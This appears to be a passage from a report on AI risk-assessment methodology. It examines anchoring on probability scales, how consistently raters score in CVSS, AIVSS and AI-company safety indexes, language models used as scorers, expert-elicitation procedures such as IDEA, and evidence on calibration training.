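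The double-sixes example could mislead assessors more. An assessor who thinks a disaster is about as likely as that run of dice would use the table to choose LL-6, which means at least 1 in 1,000 and overstates the probability at least 47-fold. Some errors raise the level and others lower it, so a reviewer can't correct for them by shifting every estimate the same way. The only safe rule is to treat each level's range as its definition and drop any example that contradicts it.

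### How far can a number or a scale pull an estimate?

Starting from an example and adjusting is risky even when the example is correct, because people tend to adjust too little. The classic demonstration is in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant, asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65, although everyone could see that the number came from a wheel. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

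A scale can have the same effect without any starting number. Norbert Schwarz and colleagues, in *Response Scales* (1985), asked people in Germany how much television they watched each day. One group chose from categories that ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", and the other from categories that ran from "up to two and a half hours" to "more than four and a half". In the first group, 16.2% reported watching more than two and a half hours, compared with 37.5% in the second. People seem to have taken the middle of the scale as normal and placed themselves in relation to it.

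The middle levels of different risk scales represent very different probabilities. The middle level of the Australian pilot scale is "possible", which includes 50%. The middle level of PRA for AI is LL-4, whose midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 1 in 32,000. An assessor who picks the middle level because they have no idea how likely something is would give probabilities on the two scales that differ by a factor of about 16,000.

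In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), Craig Fox and Robert Clemen asked different groups to assign probabilities for the same uncertain quantities, but divided the possible outcomes into different categories for each group. The answers leaned towards giving each category an equal probability, whatever the categories were. Fox and Clemen suggest that people start from an equal split and then adjust too little for what they know. The effect was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but it also appeared among leading experts in decision analysis.

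This could affect the Delphi study of 24 AI risks, in which MIT FutureTech had experts divide 100 points among five levels of harm. An equal split would give catastrophe 20%. Suppose an expert believes the chance is 5% but gives a quarter of the weight to the equal split. The expert would then answer 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 5%, or 8.75%. If the form had offered only two categories, "catastrophic" and "anything less", the equal split would be 50% and the same expert would answer 16.25%.

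The one-quarter weight is invented, and the experts rated only risks they knew about, which should have reduced the effect. But the study's most quoted result is that 18 risks reached an average of 10%, and with a one-quarter weight on the equal split, a stated 10% would reflect a belief of only 6.7%. To measure how much the five levels mattered, researchers would have to give a second group of experts a form with different levels.

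Leaving a category out has a large effect too. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, in *Fault Trees* (1978), showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start and asked how often each one caused the failure. People who saw the full diagram gave 7.8% to "all other problems". A second group saw a diagram without the starting system, the ignition or mischief. The first group had given those three causes and "all other problems" a combined 46.8%, so the second group should have given about that much to "all other problems", but they gave it 14%. Experienced garage mechanics also failed to notice how much was missing.

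This result is the more worrying one for AI risk. An assessor who works through a table of scenarios and finds each one unlikely may conclude that the system is safe, when most of the danger lies in scenarios that nobody wrote down. Mechanics collectively have centuries of experience with cars, but nobody has comparable experience with AI disasters to show what a complete list would contain.

### Five per cent or 1 in 15 million?

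The largest shift on record in this field comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran a long tournament on threats to humanity. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tournament brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts on general questions. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose answers changed enormously depending on how it asked the question. Readers discussed these results under the post *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023).

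In the first version, the graduates gave percentages. In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample ten events of known probability and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The events included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

| Median estimate, by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", with examples |
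|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The first estimate fell by a factor of 750,000 and the second by a factor of 600,000. On the PRA for AI scale, the estimate for AI went from LL-7 to LL-1.

The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so we can't tell which caused the difference in results. Some readers of the announcement suspected the format, since people mostly see percentages in contexts like elections and "1 in X" in contexts like lotteries. Others suspected the examples, and one proposed keeping "1 in X" but using more common events, such as rolling a five (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident at some point (1 in 100). A full test would need four groups, one for each combination of format and examples.

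Experts may be harder to sway. A member of the institute's staff, speaking personally, thought that most of the tournament's experts already had views on the subject and that superforecasters were used to switching between odds and percentages. Karger and colleagues found that four months of discussion hardly changed either side's mind, which suggests that their views were firm. But years of hearing the question in percentages could still have shaped those views. Even a much smaller effect would matter. The experts' median estimate for extinction caused by AI was 3%. If the other format lowered it by a factor of 100, to 0.03%, it would fall two levels.

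Comparing results across tools is therefore risky. The Delphi study asked for percentage points, like the first version of the survey. PRA for AI uses "1 in X" and lists lottery tickets and lightning strikes alongside as comparisons, like the second version. If the same experts gave lower probabilities in PRA for AI than in the Delphi study, the design of the form might explain the difference.

### When is a shift a correction?

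Any shift caused by the wheel of fortune was plainly bias, because the wheel had nothing to do with Africa. But reference examples are supposed to teach people something. Someone who writes "1%" to mean "almost impossible" may learn that 1% is 3,000 times the probability in the lightning example, and lower the estimate for a good reason. So the size of a shift doesn't show which answer is better.

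Researchers can test whether examples guide assessors or anchor them. If two accurate sets of examples lead to very different answers, at least one group's answers depend heavily on the examples. Researchers can also try both formats on rare events with good records, such as deaths from particular diseases, and see which produces more accurate answers. Or they can show people the answers they gave in each format and ask them to choose. The chance of extinction from AI can't be both 1 in 50 and 1 in 30 million, so they will need to give a reason for their choice.

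The lower figure is hard to defend as a considered estimate. It implies that AI is a third as likely to wipe out humanity by 2100 as a random newborn is to become president. Ord and colleagues' argument about flawed reasoning applies here. If a respondent admits a 1% chance that their reasons for confidence are wrong, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction in that case, the total risk is at least 1 in a million, thirty times the survey's median.

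The 2% figure isn't necessarily right either. People who answer in whole percentages can't go below 1% without writing zero, so those who think extinction is possible but very unlikely will answer 1% or more. Most of the graduates probably had no figure in mind and based their answers on cues in the question. If so, the follow-up was more a second anchor than a correction, and neither median is much use as an estimate of the risk.

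An assessor of an AI system should know more than a random graduate, and can break a scenario into steps that have some evidence behind them. The assessor can then judge each step on more than the form. The examples will have the most influence when the assessor has, as a last resort, only a feeling that something is "very unlikely".

### Would an expert notice a wrong number?

Anchoring would be less of a worry if experts reliably objected to bad figures. Murray and colleagues tested this in the small experiment mentioned earlier, while preparing a risk model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. They gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities for the scenario to review, after replacing three with false figures and writing new justifications to match.

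| Step in the attack | Original estimate | False estimate | Expert's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code on the company's machines | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high; perhaps 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collecting files to use for extortion | 90% | 25% | Unlikely to be much of an obstacle |

The expert objected to all three in the right direction, and the third objection was also well argued. The false justification there said that companies' audit logs would expose the attackers, and the expert replied that logs only help if somebody reads them. Murray and colleagues conclude that the review process works as planned, at least for cyber risk.

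The evidence is weaker than that, partly because the team had warned the expert that the scenario might contain false values, a warning few reviewers get in ordinary work. The published log also covers only the three altered steps, so readers can't see how often the expert objected to genuine estimates. A reviewer who objected to six of the twelve estimates at random would catch all three false ones about 9% of the time, and one who objected to nine at random would catch them 38% of the time.

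The replies contain a hint of anchoring. The team had raised the first figure from 50% to 85%, and the expert called it "probably a little high" and suggested 60%, still above the original. The expert may have held that view anyway. To find out, someone would have to ask a similar expert who had seen the original 50%, or no figure at all.

All six figures in the table are also in LL-8, where a cybersecurity expert has plenty of experience. The test therefore doesn't show whether anyone would notice if a step that should be 1 in 10,000 were rated 1 in 1,000. Such an error would distort the final result far more than any of these three.

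### Better ways to use examples

The simplest protection against anchoring is to let assessors make an estimate before they see the examples. Each assessor would list scenarios and choose levels using only the numerical definitions, then read the plausible qualifiers, add any scenarios they had missed and revise their levels. If the log keeps both sets of answers, the organisation can see what the examples changed. New scenarios suggest that the examples helped. If assessors add no scenarios but their levels all move towards the examples, anchoring is a more likely explanation.

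PRA for AI already has team members make independent estimates before they compare them. This protects them from one another's figures, but they all use the same table, so an example in it can still influence all of them. If the double-sixes example makes every assessor start too high, averaging their estimates won't correct the error, and their agreement will make the wrong estimate look reliable.

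The order of questions can also reduce anchoring. Murray and colleagues ask experts for the lowest and highest plausible values before the best guess. An expert who begins with a best guess may set the limits too close to it. They also give experts past frequencies and incident reports before the questions. These can anchor estimates too, but anchoring on past frequencies is reasonable because they are usually the best evidence available.

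Asking for objections is another easy way to reduce anchoring. In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (2000), Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer asked car experts to value a used car after suggesting a price of either 2,800 or 5,000 German marks. Those who heard the higher price gave higher valuations, but the gap shrank when the researchers asked for reasons why the suggested price might be wrong. An assessor could similarly write down one reason why a scenario might be a level worse than the nearest example and one reason why it might be a level milder.

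Several examples for each level would make any one example less dominant, if they differ in ways that matter. For HSL-6, one might involve a system acting alone, another a terrorist group, and a third a slow failure of food supplies that nobody intended. Three versions of the same cyberattack would probably narrow assessors' search further. Wisakanto and colleagues have seven groups of features that need both a competence row and an incompetence row, and three that need a single row. With six levels per row, that makes 102 cells. Providing three examples per cell would mean writing and checking 306 examples.

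A large set of examples would also let an organisation measure directly how much the examples affect assessors' ratings. It could show half its assessors one selection and half another, then compare the levels the two halves gave the same system.

Neither remedy tells an assessor where one level ends and the next begins. Pairs of examples from either side of a boundary do. For likelihood, coin tosses can supply all the pairs, and anyone can check them by doubling:

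| Boundary | Just above it | Just below it |
|---|---|---|
| LL-8 / LL-7 (1 in 10) | 3 heads in a row: 1 in 8 | 4 heads: 1 in 16 |
| LL-7 / LL-6 (1 in 100) | 6 heads: 1 in 64 | 7 heads: 1 in 128 |
| LL-6 / LL-5 (1 in 1,000) | 9 heads: 1 in 512 | 10 heads: 1 in 1,024 |
| LL-5 / LL-4 (1 in 10,000) | 13 heads: 1 in 8,192 | 14 heads: 1 in 16,384 |
| LL-4 / LL-3 (1 in 100,000) | 16 heads: 1 in 65,536 | 17 heads: 1 in 131,072 |
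| LL-3 / LL-2 (1 in 1 million) | 19 heads: 1 in 524,288 | 20 heads: 1 in 1,048,576 |
| LL-2 / LL-1 (1 in 10 million) | 23 heads: 1 in 8,388,608 | 24 heads: 1 in 16,777,216 |

Few people have a sense of how unlikely 24 heads in a row is, so a table like this would work best next to more familiar events. The table's advantage is that an error would be easy to spot.

For severity, a pair of examples can describe the same scenario at two sizes. The two-week outage at ten hospitals killed an estimated 70 people. At the same rate, an outage at 90 hospitals would kill 630 (HSL-2), and one at 110 would kill 770 (HSL-3). An assessor who sees both learns that the number of hospitals decides the level, rather than the cleverness of the attack. An assessor who sees only one dramatic HSL-3 example could easily conclude that cleverness decides it.

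No published study has tested any of these remedies with assessors of AI risk, and the remedies partly conflict, since boundary pairs built from one scenario don't help assessors find others. Estimating first takes the least effort because it needs no new examples, only a different order of work. It would also have exposed the errors in the likelihood table sooner, since an assessor who had already written "1 in 5,000, LL-5" would have wondered why four of a kind was at LL-4.

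## Do assessors who share a rubric give the same scores?

Assessors who share a rubric often score the same case differently, even when the rubric is an industry standard they have used for years. Sometimes one assessor is stricter than another. Sometimes an assessor gives a case a different score the second time, without any new information. Sometimes two assessors answer different questions without noticing, for example when one estimates the chance of a harmful answer per conversation and the other estimates the chance per year.

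The remedy for disagreement between assessors depends on its cause. Averaging several assessors' scores evens out differences in strictness and day-to-day variation. If assessors read the question differently, someone has to rewrite it, because averaging would only mix answers to different questions. To tell these causes apart, researchers need many people to score the same cases, ideally more than once. The best study of this kind comes from software security.

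### Experienced users, the same flaws, different answers

In version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), an assessor answers eight multiple-choice questions about a security flaw, and a formula converts the answers into a severity score from 0 to 10. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are "medium", 7.0 to 8.9 "high", and 9.0 or more "critical".

In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 people, who had used CVSS for an average of 6.5 years, to score four flaws each from a set of eight. The researchers focused on three questions that experts had called troublesome. In the table, Finn's coefficient is 0 when answers vary as much as random ones would and 1 when everyone agrees.

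| Question | Flaw | Most common answer | Finn's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the victim do something? | Reflected cross-site scripting | Yes (76%) | 0.25 |
| Must the victim do something? | Stored cross-site scripting | Yes (58%) | 0.02 |
| Where does the attack come from? | Harmful download in Google Chrome | The network (about 70%) | 0.33 |
| Where does the attack come from? | Harmful file in Adobe Acrobat | The local machine (about 60%) | 0.21 |
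| Does the damage spread beyond the flawed component? | Five different flaws | No (about 60% each time) | 0.04–0.08 |

In stored cross-site scripting, an attacker plants harmful code in a web page, and the code runs in the browser of anyone who visits. Participants disagreed about whether visiting the page counts as an action by the user. It does according to the official examples, but many participants evidently didn't know that.

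Results were even worse overall for the question about spreading damage, which CVSS calls Scope. With a 60–40 split, two assessors picked at random agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). One participant compared asking ten people to "10 coin tosses". The split hardly changed from flaw to flaw, which suggests the answers depended more on how people understood the question than on the flaw.

One such answer can change the severity band. Take a flaw that anyone can exploit over the network without a login, and that does limited damage to the secrecy and accuracy of data. If the damage spreads, the flaw scores 6.1 (medium) when the victim must act and 7.2 (high) when the victim needn't. An assessor who thinks the victim must act and the damage doesn't spread gets 5.4.

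Nine months later, 59 of the participants rescored two flaws they had scored before, mixed in with two that were new to them. Of the 118 repeat ratings, 67 (57%) fell in the same severity band as before, 24 were lower and 27 were higher. Since the changes went about equally in both directions, people had not become generally stricter or more lenient. Forty of the 59 changed their severity rating for at least one flaw. The researchers had deliberately picked flaws that caused a lot of disagreement the first time, so repeat ratings of routine flaws would probably match more than 57% of the time. Still, much of the disagreement between assessors may come from inconsistency in each assessor's own ratings.

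Participants with more years of CVSS work were no more likely to give the officially correct answers. Those who consulted the official documents while scoring did better, but about 30% of the sample had never read them. All the personal factors together explained only 12% of the variation, so Wunder and colleagues mainly blamed unclear questions and guidance that was scattered across three documents.

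Some assessors also choose their answers to produce a score they have already decided on. One participant admitted to arbitrarily choosing "physical" as the attack route to bring the result down to "low". This is easy in any rubric that displays the final score as the assessor fills it in, and an organisation that compared only final scores would not notice.

### Eight raters and a payment system for AI agents

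The closest equivalent for AI gave a much better result. The AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), from the security non-profit OWASP, combines a CVSS score with ratings of ten features that can make an attack on an AI agent worse, such as its autonomy and its use of tools. Each feature gets 0, 0.5 or 1, so together they add up to between 0 and 10. For attacks that researchers have demonstrated but criminals haven't yet used, and with no safeguards in place, the formula is:

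AIVSS = 0.97 × (CVSS + sum of the ten features) / 2

Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, applied it to 48 threats to the Agent Payments Protocol, Google's system for letting AI agents buy things on a person's behalf. One rater scored all 48. Eight other people, from universities and industry, worked through two practice cases and then independently rated threats from a sample of 25. Each of the eight rated the same five threats plus ten from one of two batches, for 120 ratings in total. They answered the 11 CVSS questions and rated the ten features but didn't calculate a score or choose a band, which made it harder to work backwards from a result they had in mind.

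The resulting bands matched the original rater's in 111 of the 120 cases, or 92.5%. Because the standard was one person's scores, this measures agreement, not accuracy.

### Why did AIVSS do so much better?

The CVSS figures in the table above are for single questions and the AIVSS figure is for the final band, so they aren't directly comparable. The nearest comparison is the repeat survey, in which people matched their own earlier band 57% of the time. The eight strangers who used AIVSS agreed with each other more often than that, which needs some explaining.

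| | CVSS study | AIVSS test |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 196, of whom 59 rated again | 8 |
| Cases | Eight flaws, mostly of kinds that people argue about | 25 threats to one payment system |
| Preparation | No practice cases | Two practice cases |
| Same band | 57% (same person, nine months apart) | 92.5% (against one reference rater) |

Part of the explanation is that raters had fewer chances to read a question differently. AIVSS uses CVSS 4.0, which dropped Scope and has separate answers for a passive victim, who might just visit a page, and one who takes an active step. Aviv and colleagues also added rules, such as when a rater may count an AI system's unpredictability, and told raters which version of the payment system to assume for each threat.

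The formula also makes disagreement between raters harder to see. One of the threats involves reusing an old payment authorisation. If a rater decides that interaction between several agents makes it worse, the feature total rises from 4 to 5 and the score rises from 6.3 to 6.7, which is still medium. Because AIVSS averages two numbers, a disagreement that changes a CVSS score by 1.1 points changes the AIVSS score by only about half a point.

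AIVSS has the same cut-offs as CVSS, but averaging makes its bands wider in practice. A threat is medium if its CVSS score and feature total add up to between about 8.1 and 14.3 out of 20. Even a flaw with the maximum CVSS score of 10 would need 8.5 of the 10 feature points to be critical. Most threats are therefore unlikely to change band when assessors disagree. Near a boundary, though, the smallest possible disagreement, half a point on one feature, can change the band. The threat of feeding an agent misleading text before it authorises a payment scores 7.2 (high), but would score 6.9 (medium) with half a point less on a single feature.

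Agreement also depends on the mix of threats. Only 8 of the 48 reach the high band in any version of the payment system, so someone who knew nothing about security could rate no threat as high and still match the original rater on 40 of the 48, or 83%. The sample of 25 is a harder test than the full set because it included some threats near the boundary. But the published account doesn't give the number in each band, so readers can't work out how much of the 92.5% an uninformed rater could have matched.

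Aviv and colleagues also report two measures of agreement that correct for chance. Gwet's AC2, which is less affected when most cases fall in one band, is 0.98. Krippendorff's alpha is 0.80, with a 95% interval from 0.52 to 0.98, so the result is consistent with anything from mediocre to near-perfect agreement. Both measures give partial credit for near misses, and with the weighting used here, two raters one band apart on a five-band scale lose only a sixteenth of the credit. That is generous, because the researchers used the step from medium to high to decide which threats to build demonstration attacks for.

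Partial credit had a similar effect in the CVSS study. For a flaw that lets an attacker intercept traffic, about 60% of participants chose "network" and nearly 30% chose "adjacent network", and Finn's coefficient was 0.75. Answers for the Chrome flaw split 70–30, but the coefficient was only 0.33, mainly because the two popular answers are further apart on the list.

Agreement was lower in a study that used yes-or-no questions, which leave no room for partial credit for near misses. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents a rubric for judging how far people can rely on a given test of language models. Five co-authors separately checked one such test, BBQ, against 196 possible precautions. They were unanimous on 117, split four to one on 33 and three to two on 46. On average, two assessors therefore agreed about 79% of the time,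 but Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to larger groups, was only 0.53. The disagreements came mostly from plain mistakes and from questions that called for subjective judgement. The five assessors had helped to write the rubric, so outsiders might well agree less often.

### Grades for AI companies

Several organisations publish grades for how well AI companies manage risk, and journalists and policymakers compare the grades. It is hard to find out whether a second set of graders would give the same grades.

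For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators. Each expert graded only some areas and decided how much weight to give each indicator. Two experts could therefore agree on every fact about a company and still grade it differently, for example if one gave the most weight to outside testing and the other to whistleblower protection. The institute averages the grades and keeps the individual ones confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how closely the experts agreed.

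This matters most for close results. Z.ai scored 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud 0.87 on a scale that runs to 4.3. If four experts graded an area and one of them raised a single grade by a third of a letter, the company's overall score would rise by 0.0125, more than the 0.01 gap between the two. The gap between Anthropic (2.66) and Mistral (0.33) is far too large for such a change to close. Publishing the range of grades for each company, without naming the experts, would show readers which differences to take seriously.

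In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), SaferAI scored the written safety policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria with fixed weights. SaferAI published a quotation and its reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so readers can check them.

But they didn't have two people score the same policy independently. One researcher scored three of the four areas, another scored the fourth, and two colleagues reviewed the results until few disagreements remained. Reviewers who see a score before forming an opinion may anchor on it, and this process was designed to end in agreement. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people could disagree over whether a policy "partially" addresses a criterion (25%) or "moderately" addresses it (50%). If all criteria had equal weight, changing three scores from 25% to 50% would raise a company's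 total by more than one percentage point, which is the gap between Meta (21%) and Google DeepMind (20%).

The AI Safety Index and AI Lab Watch both rank those two companies the other way round, with AI Lab Watch giving Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The three projects may not actually disagree, because SaferAI scored only what companies promise in their policies, while the other two also considered things like published safety research. Readers who treat all three as measures of "safety" misunderstand what was scored, just as assessors do when they misread a question.

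### Language models as scorers

A language model can score thousands of cases, never gets bored and usually agrees with itself. It agrees less well with other models. For *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), researchers had Google's Gemma 4 rate the quality of argument in group discussions three times, and then had Gemini 3.1 Pro do the same. These are the results for whole groups:

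| Comparison | Correlation | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma with its own repeat runs | 0.954 | 0.953 |
| Gemma with Gemini | 0.879 | 0.790 |

Both measures are 1 for perfect agreement, but only this form of intraclass correlation falls when one scorer is higher than the other by a constant amount. The gap between 0.879 and 0.790 suggests that one model gave systematically higher scores. Two models like this could rank AI systems in nearly the same order and still put many of them at different risk levels. Google makes both models, so models from different companies may differ more.

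In *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (2026), three models marked students' oral exams with a shared rubric. In the first term, Gemini gave an average of 16.3 out of 20, GPT-5 gave 13.7 and Claude gave 13.0. A teacher who ran Gemini ten times would have got very consistent marks, but they would have been more than three points higher than Claude's on average.

MIT's AI Incident Tracker is probably the largest use of a language model as a scorer in AI risk. According to the project, its model agrees with a consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. The project hasn't yet published the figures, and without them the comparison means little, because two experts may not agree very well.

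Raw agreement would be especially misleading here. Most incidents cause only a few of the tracker's 13 kinds of harm, and the tracker rates a kind of harm as "negligible" when none is reported. Suppose an incident caused only financial harm, and two raters disagree about how severe that harm was but mark the other 12 kinds as negligible. They agree on 12 of 13 ratings, or 92%, but disagree about the only harm the incident caused. A useful report would give agreement separately for each kind of harm, and for the incidents where at least one rater saw more than negligible harm.

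### Estimate, discuss, estimate again

When assessors disagree, the usual remedy is to have them explain their reasons and then revise their scores. It matters that they score before they talk, because otherwise the most senior or most confident person's number can become everyone's starting point.

The IDEA protocol, which SaferAI used in its pilot on cyberattacks, is a well-tested version of this procedure. Its name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate":

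1. Each expert studies the question and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess.
2. A facilitator shows the group everyone's estimates without names. The experts compare evidence, look for reasons why the extreme answers might be right, and clear up any differences in how they read the question.
3. Each expert privately makes a second estimate. Nobody has to agree with anybody.
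4. The facilitator combines the second estimates, usually by taking a simple average.

Victoria Hemming and colleagues tested the protocol in *Eliciting Improved Quantitative Judgements Using the IDEA Protocol* (2018). They divided 76 people with varying expertise into eight groups and asked them to estimate 14 future outcomes on Australia's Great Barrier Reef. They later compared the estimates with what happened. The groups' combined estimates were almost always better than those of individuals. Discussion improved both group and individual estimates, partly because it exposed ambiguous wording.

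A second test involved predicting whether published social science findings would hold up if the research were repeated. In *Predicting Reliability through Structured Expert Elicitation* (2023), Hannah Fraser and colleagues reported that a process based on IDEA predicted correctly 84% of the time in a validation study. That is impressive, but it doesn't show how much the discussion improved accuracy, since the private estimates made beforehand may already have been good.

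Both tests used questions about events that aren't extremely rare and whose outcomes are known fairly soon. They are good evidence that the procedure works for something like a step in a cyberattack, but much weaker evidence that it works for estimating the probability of a catastrophe.

### Do converging assessors become more accurate?

Agreement after discussion is no proof of accuracy, and even an improvement in individual accuracy can be an illusion. For any group of estimates:

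average squared error of the individuals = (group average − truth)² + variance of the estimates

Suppose the right likelihood level for a scenario is LL-5, and four assessors choose LL-6, LL-7, LL-7 and LL-8. Their average is 7, which is two levels too high. Their squared errors are 1, 4, 4 and 9, which average 4.5. Of that, 4 comes from the error in the group's average and 0.5 from the spread of the scores. If they all move to LL-7 out of politeness, the average squared error falls to 4. The individual scores are then more accurate on average, but the group has learned nothing and will report the same wrong level with more confidence. A fair test of discussion therefore has to compare the group's average before and after, as the reef study did.

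When three models marked oral exams, all three agreed exactly on 29% of rubric scores before they saw one another's assessments and on 74% afterwards.

| Model | Average mark before | Average mark after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 16.3 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5 | 13.7 | 14.0 |
| Claude | 13.0 | 13.9 |
| All three | 14.3 | 14.3 |

Gemini and Claude each closed about two-thirds of their distance from the average, and the overall average stayed at 14.3, as they would if the models had simply compromised. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* interprets Gemini's large change as a sign of real revision, because the most lenient model moved furthest. But Gemini also started furthest from the average, so compromising would also have moved it furthest. The models may have corrected errors for individual students, but only a comparison with an independent standard could show whether they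 did.

Experiments with people suggest that what they exchange matters. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues had 144 people answer factual questions repeatedly. Some saw other people's answers between rounds, but not the reasons for them. Their estimates moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group as a whole became no more accurate.

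Joaquin Navajas and colleagues found the opposite when people could talk. In *Aggregated Knowledge from a Small Number of Debates Outperforms the Wisdom of Large Crowds* (2018), members of a live audience of 5,180 answered general-knowledge questions alone and then in groups of five. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers. The groups worked separately, so one group's mistakes didn't spread to the others.

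For AI risk, this suggests running several small panels and comparing their results, instead of holding one large meeting. The comparison would at least show when the answer depends on who is on the panel. SaferAI's two expert groups, for example, reached very different conclusions about how much a capable model helps criminals, and a single panel would have hidden that. Experts in the large Delphi study of 24 AI risks did exchange reasons, but nobody can yet check whether their revised estimates were better.

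### Recalibration in PRA for AI

PRA for AI has a procedure of this kind, which Wisakanto and colleagues adapted from the Delphi technique. When team members' independent estimates differ significantly, they compare their assumptions and evidence, and may find a route to harm that some of them had missed. They don't have to agree fully, and the team keeps the highest estimate that still seems well justified.

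Assessors discuss only the scenarios on which they disagree, so an error they all share, such as one caused by a misplaced example in the likelihood table, enters the report without discussion. Teams could guard against this by also discussing a random sample of the scenarios on which they agreed. They should also decide in advance how large a gap requires discussion, since otherwise a tired team can decide that no gap is significant.

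Keeping the highest estimate has a side effect that grows with the size of the team. Suppose each assessor has a 20% chance of choosing one level too high and a 20% chance of choosing one level too low, independently of the others. Without any discussion, the recorded level would be too high this often:

| Assessors | Chance that the highest estimate is too high |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 36% |
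| 5 | 67% |

Discussion should remove some of these errors, but probably not all, because an estimate that is one level too high is often easy to defend. A system assessed by five people may therefore look riskier than an identical one assessed by one person. The workbook records whether an individual or a team did the assessment, but anyone comparing two systems would also need to know the team's size. Recording the median next to the highest estimate would make such comparisons fairer and keep the cautious figure for decisions.

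As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a study of how closely people using PRA for AI agree. Wisakanto and colleagues say that results "may not be perfectly reproducible", and suggest that the workbook's standard format could support future studies of consistency.

The CVSS and AIVSS results are a poor guide to what such a study would find, because in both cases the researchers gave everyone the same list of flaws or threats. Under PRA for AI, assessors have to think of the scenarios themselves. Two teams could apply the severity and likelihood scales identically and still reach different results if only one thought of an attack on a hospital supplier. The overall result is the highest risk level across scenarios, so missing a single scenario can change it by several levels.

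## What do calibration exercises before an assessment achieve?

A calibration exercise gives assessors practice at scoring or estimating, usually with feedback, before their answers count. Expert reviewers of PRA for AI asked for such exercises, and Wisakanto and colleagues described the request as important. The workbook still doesn't seem to include any. In August 2025 the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment was planning to add more calibration tables but listed no exercises, and in November it was still offering the version released a year earlier. Assessors only have to read a table, but in an exercise they have to commit to an answer and then learn where they went wrong.

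No published trial appears to have tested calibration exercises on people who assess AI risk. Touzet and colleagues recommend combining expert elicitation with calibration, but list large-scale calibrated expert judgement as future work. The evidence therefore comes from other fields and covers three exercises with different purposes.

| Exercise | What people do | What it is meant to improve |
|---|---|---|
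| Probability training | Give probabilities for questions with known answers, then see how often they were right | Probability calibration |
| Rater training | Score sample cases, then compare their scores with reference scores | Rater agreement |
| Test questions for weighting | Give ranges for quantities that the organisers can check | The panel's combined estimate, by giving better experts more weight |

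### Probability training

In basic probability training, people answer general-knowledge questions, state how sure they are of each answer and then find out how often they were right at each level of confidence. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, gave one group eleven sessions of 200 questions each. The group improved considerably, almost entirely after the first round of feedback. A second group, which had only three sessions, showed the same pattern. The skill carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others.

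Three to twelve months later, fifteen of these people took another test of 500 questions, such as whether Las Vegas or Miami had more inhabitants. In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff compared the fifteen with twelve untrained people and eight specialists in probability judgement, including themselves.

| Group | Correct answers | Average confidence minus accuracy | Correct when "certain" |
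|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.4% | +5.7 points | 85% |
| Trained | 66.7% | −2.9 points | 96% |
| Specialists | 75.0% | −6.8 points | 97% |

The specialists knew that people tend to be overconfident, and they overcorrected. The trained group's confidence was closest to the right level, but Lichtenstein and Fischhoff doubted that the training was the reason. When accuracy rose by 10 points between hard and easy questions, the trained group's confidence rose by only about 3 points, slightly less than the untrained group's. People who barely adjust for difficulty will look well calibrated on any test where their usual confidence happens to match their accuracy, and this test was about as hard as the trained group's practice questions. Questions about future AI harms are much harder than a quiz, so assessors who trained on a quiz could easily become overconfident again.

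The best evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in four forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community between 2011 and 2015. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that the team randomly assigned volunteers to training or no training. The volunteers then chose among 100 to 150 forecasting questions a year, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. The training took less than an hour and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, update on new evidence, average independent estimates and watch for common biases.

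| Tournament | Brier score, untrained | Brier score, trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10–11% |
| 2012–13 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 2013–14 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 2014–15 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

This is a good result for an hour's work, and the trained forecasters were still ahead at the end of each tournament, but the absolute gain is small. On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who gives the true outcome a 54.2% chance scores 0.42, and one who gives it 56.4% scores 0.38. In PRA for AI, each likelihood level from LL-1 to LL-8 covers a tenfold range of probability, so an improvement of that size would rarely move an estimate to a different level.

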